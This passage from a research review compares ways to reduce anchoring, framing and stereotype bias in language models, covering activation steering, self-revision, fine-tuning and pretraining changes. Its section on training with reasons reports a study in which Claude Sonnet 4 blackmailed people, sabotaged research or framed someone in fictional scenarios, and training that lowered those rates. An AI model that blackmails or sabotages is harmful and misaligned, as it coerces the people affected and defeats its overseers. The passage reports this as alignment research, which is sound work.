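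Asking for several estimates lowered the index from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3 8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed little anchoring when they answered directly, so there was little to correct. (A model that knows the answer has no need of an anchor, so this says less about quantities it doesn't know.)

The study included 45 tests of various biases and formats, all planned in advance. Only one showed an effect clearly larger than the study's threshold for importance, and that effect was harmful. In that test, gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and then asked for the event's probability, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for several estimates increased the model's average error by 10.7 points.

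A later experiment compared four ways of answering, with results averaged over four models. Some questions tested framing by presenting the same facts in two ways. In an invented example of this type, 60% of patients receive a treatment that succeeds 50% of the time, and the rest receive one that succeeds 40% of the time. A second version gives the failure rates instead, 50% and 60%. In both versions, the model has to calculate the overall chance of success, which is 46%. In other questions, the model had to update a probability after new evidence.

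| Way of answering | Average error when updating a probability (points) | Gap between the two wordings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One direct estimate | 5.05 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic worked out step by step | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 4.04 |

Using several estimates reduced the framing gap but made the other errors worse. Asking for weights did more harm than the way the estimates were combined, since ignoring the weights and taking a simple average of the same answers changed the results by less than 0.1 points.

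Working step by step eliminated the framing gap, which seems to conflict with the finding that longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce bias. The difference is probably due to the tasks. These questions have an answer that can be calculated, and the calculation is the same once the model has turned failures into successes, whereas no calculation settles whether a patient should have surgery. The effect also depended on the prompt. Telling models to make a starting estimate and then adjust it cut the framing gap from 22 to 11 points in Nemotron 3.5 120B but raised it from 13 to 33 in GPT-4o mini.

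### Steering a model's internal activity

Instructions leave it to the model to correct itself. Steering instead changes the numbers inside the network while it writes. Huang and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen pairs of prompts, one describing mental shortcuts as efficient and reasonable and the other warning that they can cause systematic errors. The average difference in internal activity between the two gave them a direction $v$, which they subtracted from the activity $h$ at one layer:

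$$h' = h-\alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. At the best settings, steering reduced bias scores by 26–32%. For biases of judgement, the best settings were $\alpha=2.6$ in Llama and $\alpha=3.0$ in Qwen.

The tests of ability used weaker steering. Llama's average score on 25 benchmarks hardly changed, but only at $\alpha=0.1$, which cut its judgement bias by about 6%. At $\alpha=2.2$, Qwen's bias fell by 13.5% and its average score dropped by 19 points. These results don't show that steering can cut bias by a quarter or more without reducing ability.

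A further test compared steering in the chosen direction with steering in random directions, and found no significant difference in any of eight comparisons across models and types of bias. At $\alpha=1.5$, the chosen direction lowered Llama's judgement bias score by 0.121, and random directions lowered it by 0.111. In Qwen, the reductions were 0.120 and 0.123. This casts doubt on the method, because disturbing the network in almost any direction seems to have been enough to lower the scores, and a sufficiently disturbed model also loses the ability to give sensible answers.

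### Fine-tuning and self-revision

Raj and colleagues found that fine-tuning on their 500 worked examples did little by itself, but self-revision worked much better. In self-revision, the model first answers as usual. It then receives its answer with one of five procedures adapted from research on human prejudice, and rewrites the answer. One procedure tells the model to focus on the individual rather than the group, gather details about that person, and adjust its judgement.

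The table shows how many percentage points Llama 3.1 8B was from an unbiased score on four tests. WinoGender is another test of how models link pronouns with occupations.

| Test | No correction | Fine-tuning | Self-revision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 15.2 | 14.2 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| StereoSet | 8.3 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| WinoBias | 27.7 | 26.1 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| WinoGender | 19.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 14.2 |

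The best result was an average bias of 2% with 90% accuracy on tests of common sense and school science. The published scores suggest that this result came from Qwen3.5 27B, whose average bias was only about 8% before correction. Unlike several rival methods, the correction generally preserved accuracy on the reasoning tests. It requires a second call to the model, which doubles the time per answer.

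The improvement was much less clear when the model wrote freely. Raj and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B continue sentences about people from different groups, and a classifier judged how each text portrayed them. Self-revision did not detectably change the overall share of negative portrayals, which was 10.7% without correction and 10.3% with it. The share fell from 20.9% to 13.1% in sentences about how much respect people receive, but rose from 0.5% to 7.5% in sentences about occupations. Adding a description of the procedures to the original prompt worked better here, reducing the overall share to 5.6%.

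Fine-tuning on examples about gender also reduced bias on other dimensions, such as age and race, by up to 14.8%. But these are all social stereotypes, and a procedure for questioning a stereotype wouldn't obviously help a model ignore an irrelevant number. A similar procedure for framing would be easy to write. The model would convert the survival rate into a mortality rate, answer again, and explain any change in its advice. Raj and colleagues didn't test anything of this kind.

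### Training on reasons

Anthropic's work on misbehaving assistants gives some evidence on whether later training can reach beyond its own examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional scenarios in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. They fine-tuned it on different data:

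| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |

The researchers reached the same improvement with 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. That is about a 28th of the text in the last row. The model trained this way also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's statement of its values, misbehaviour was 19%.

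They also trained base models on documents about those values and on stories about admirable AIs, before any chat training. With a large set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

OpenAI had less success with added documents. In realistic conversations and tasks with software tools, its model did about equally well whether the documents showed AI behaving well or badly. This is compatible with the result from Kutasov and colleagues, who had to try many datasets to find ones that carried over. Neither study measured anchoring or the framing effect. At most, the experiments suggest that if a developer wants consistent medical advice, the training data should include the reasons the wording doesn't matter, and not just pairs of matching answers.

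### Whether a bias from pretraining needs a remedy there

Yahia and colleagues called for debiasing during pretraining because stereotypes persisted through ordinary post-training. But when Raj and colleagues targeted stereotypes directly, self-revision reduced how often Llama preferred the stereotypical sentence on CrowS-Pairs from 65% to 46%, without changing the model's weights. The origin of a bias therefore doesn't determine the best stage at which to correct it.

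The origin of a bias helps to predict where a correction will fail. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when later training hasn't prepared it for a situation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. By the same reasoning, a model trained to give consistent advice to patients might still show a framing effect when it works alone on a company's budget. This is the best argument for correcting the pretraining corpus, although text added to the corpus can also have narrow effects.

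The practical differences are clearer:

| Correction | Main cost | Whom it reaches | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A few more words per question | Users of one product | Delete it |
| Self-revision | Twice the time per answer | Users of one product | Drop the second call |
| Steering | Possible loss of ability | Users of a model whose operator can alter its internal activity | Switch it off |
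| Fine-tuning | Examples and a short training run | Users of the tuned model | Restore the earlier weights |
| Changed pretraining text | Part or all of a pretraining run | Everyone who builds on the base model | Retrain from an earlier checkpoint |

Being able to reverse a correction easily is useful when correcting one bias can worsen another, as the instruction in *CogBias* may have done. But a correction that takes little processor time per answer can take a lot in total if a model needs it for every answer. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 processor-hours, or 72 million seconds, to train each of their models. If revising an answer with a second call took two seconds of processor time, 36 million revisions would use as much. For a developer who already plans to pretrain a new model, the only added work would be preparing the text.

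A correction made earlier in training doesn't necessarily last longer. OpenAI found that the effects of documents about misbehaving AI tended to disappear after a model learned to reason, but the documents in *Teaching Claude Why* had a lasting effect. An instruction lasts as long as the operator keeps it in the prompt, but anyone who downloads the model can leave it out.

A few experiments have compared corrections to pretraining with corrections made afterwards, with different results. Korbak and colleagues reduced toxic text much more by changing pretraining than by fine-tuning afterwards. Qian and colleagues found that rewriting the data for a particular task made their larger model slightly fairer than rewriting its pretraining corpus did.

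No published study appears to have compared continued pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting as ways to reduce anchoring or framing effects. Such a study would use three copies of one base model. One copy would go through continued pretraining on a set of paired cases, the second would be fine-tuned on the same cases, and the third would only be given an instruction to check both wordings. The researchers would then test all three on unfamiliar kinds of decision, once immediately and again after further training on unrelated tasks.
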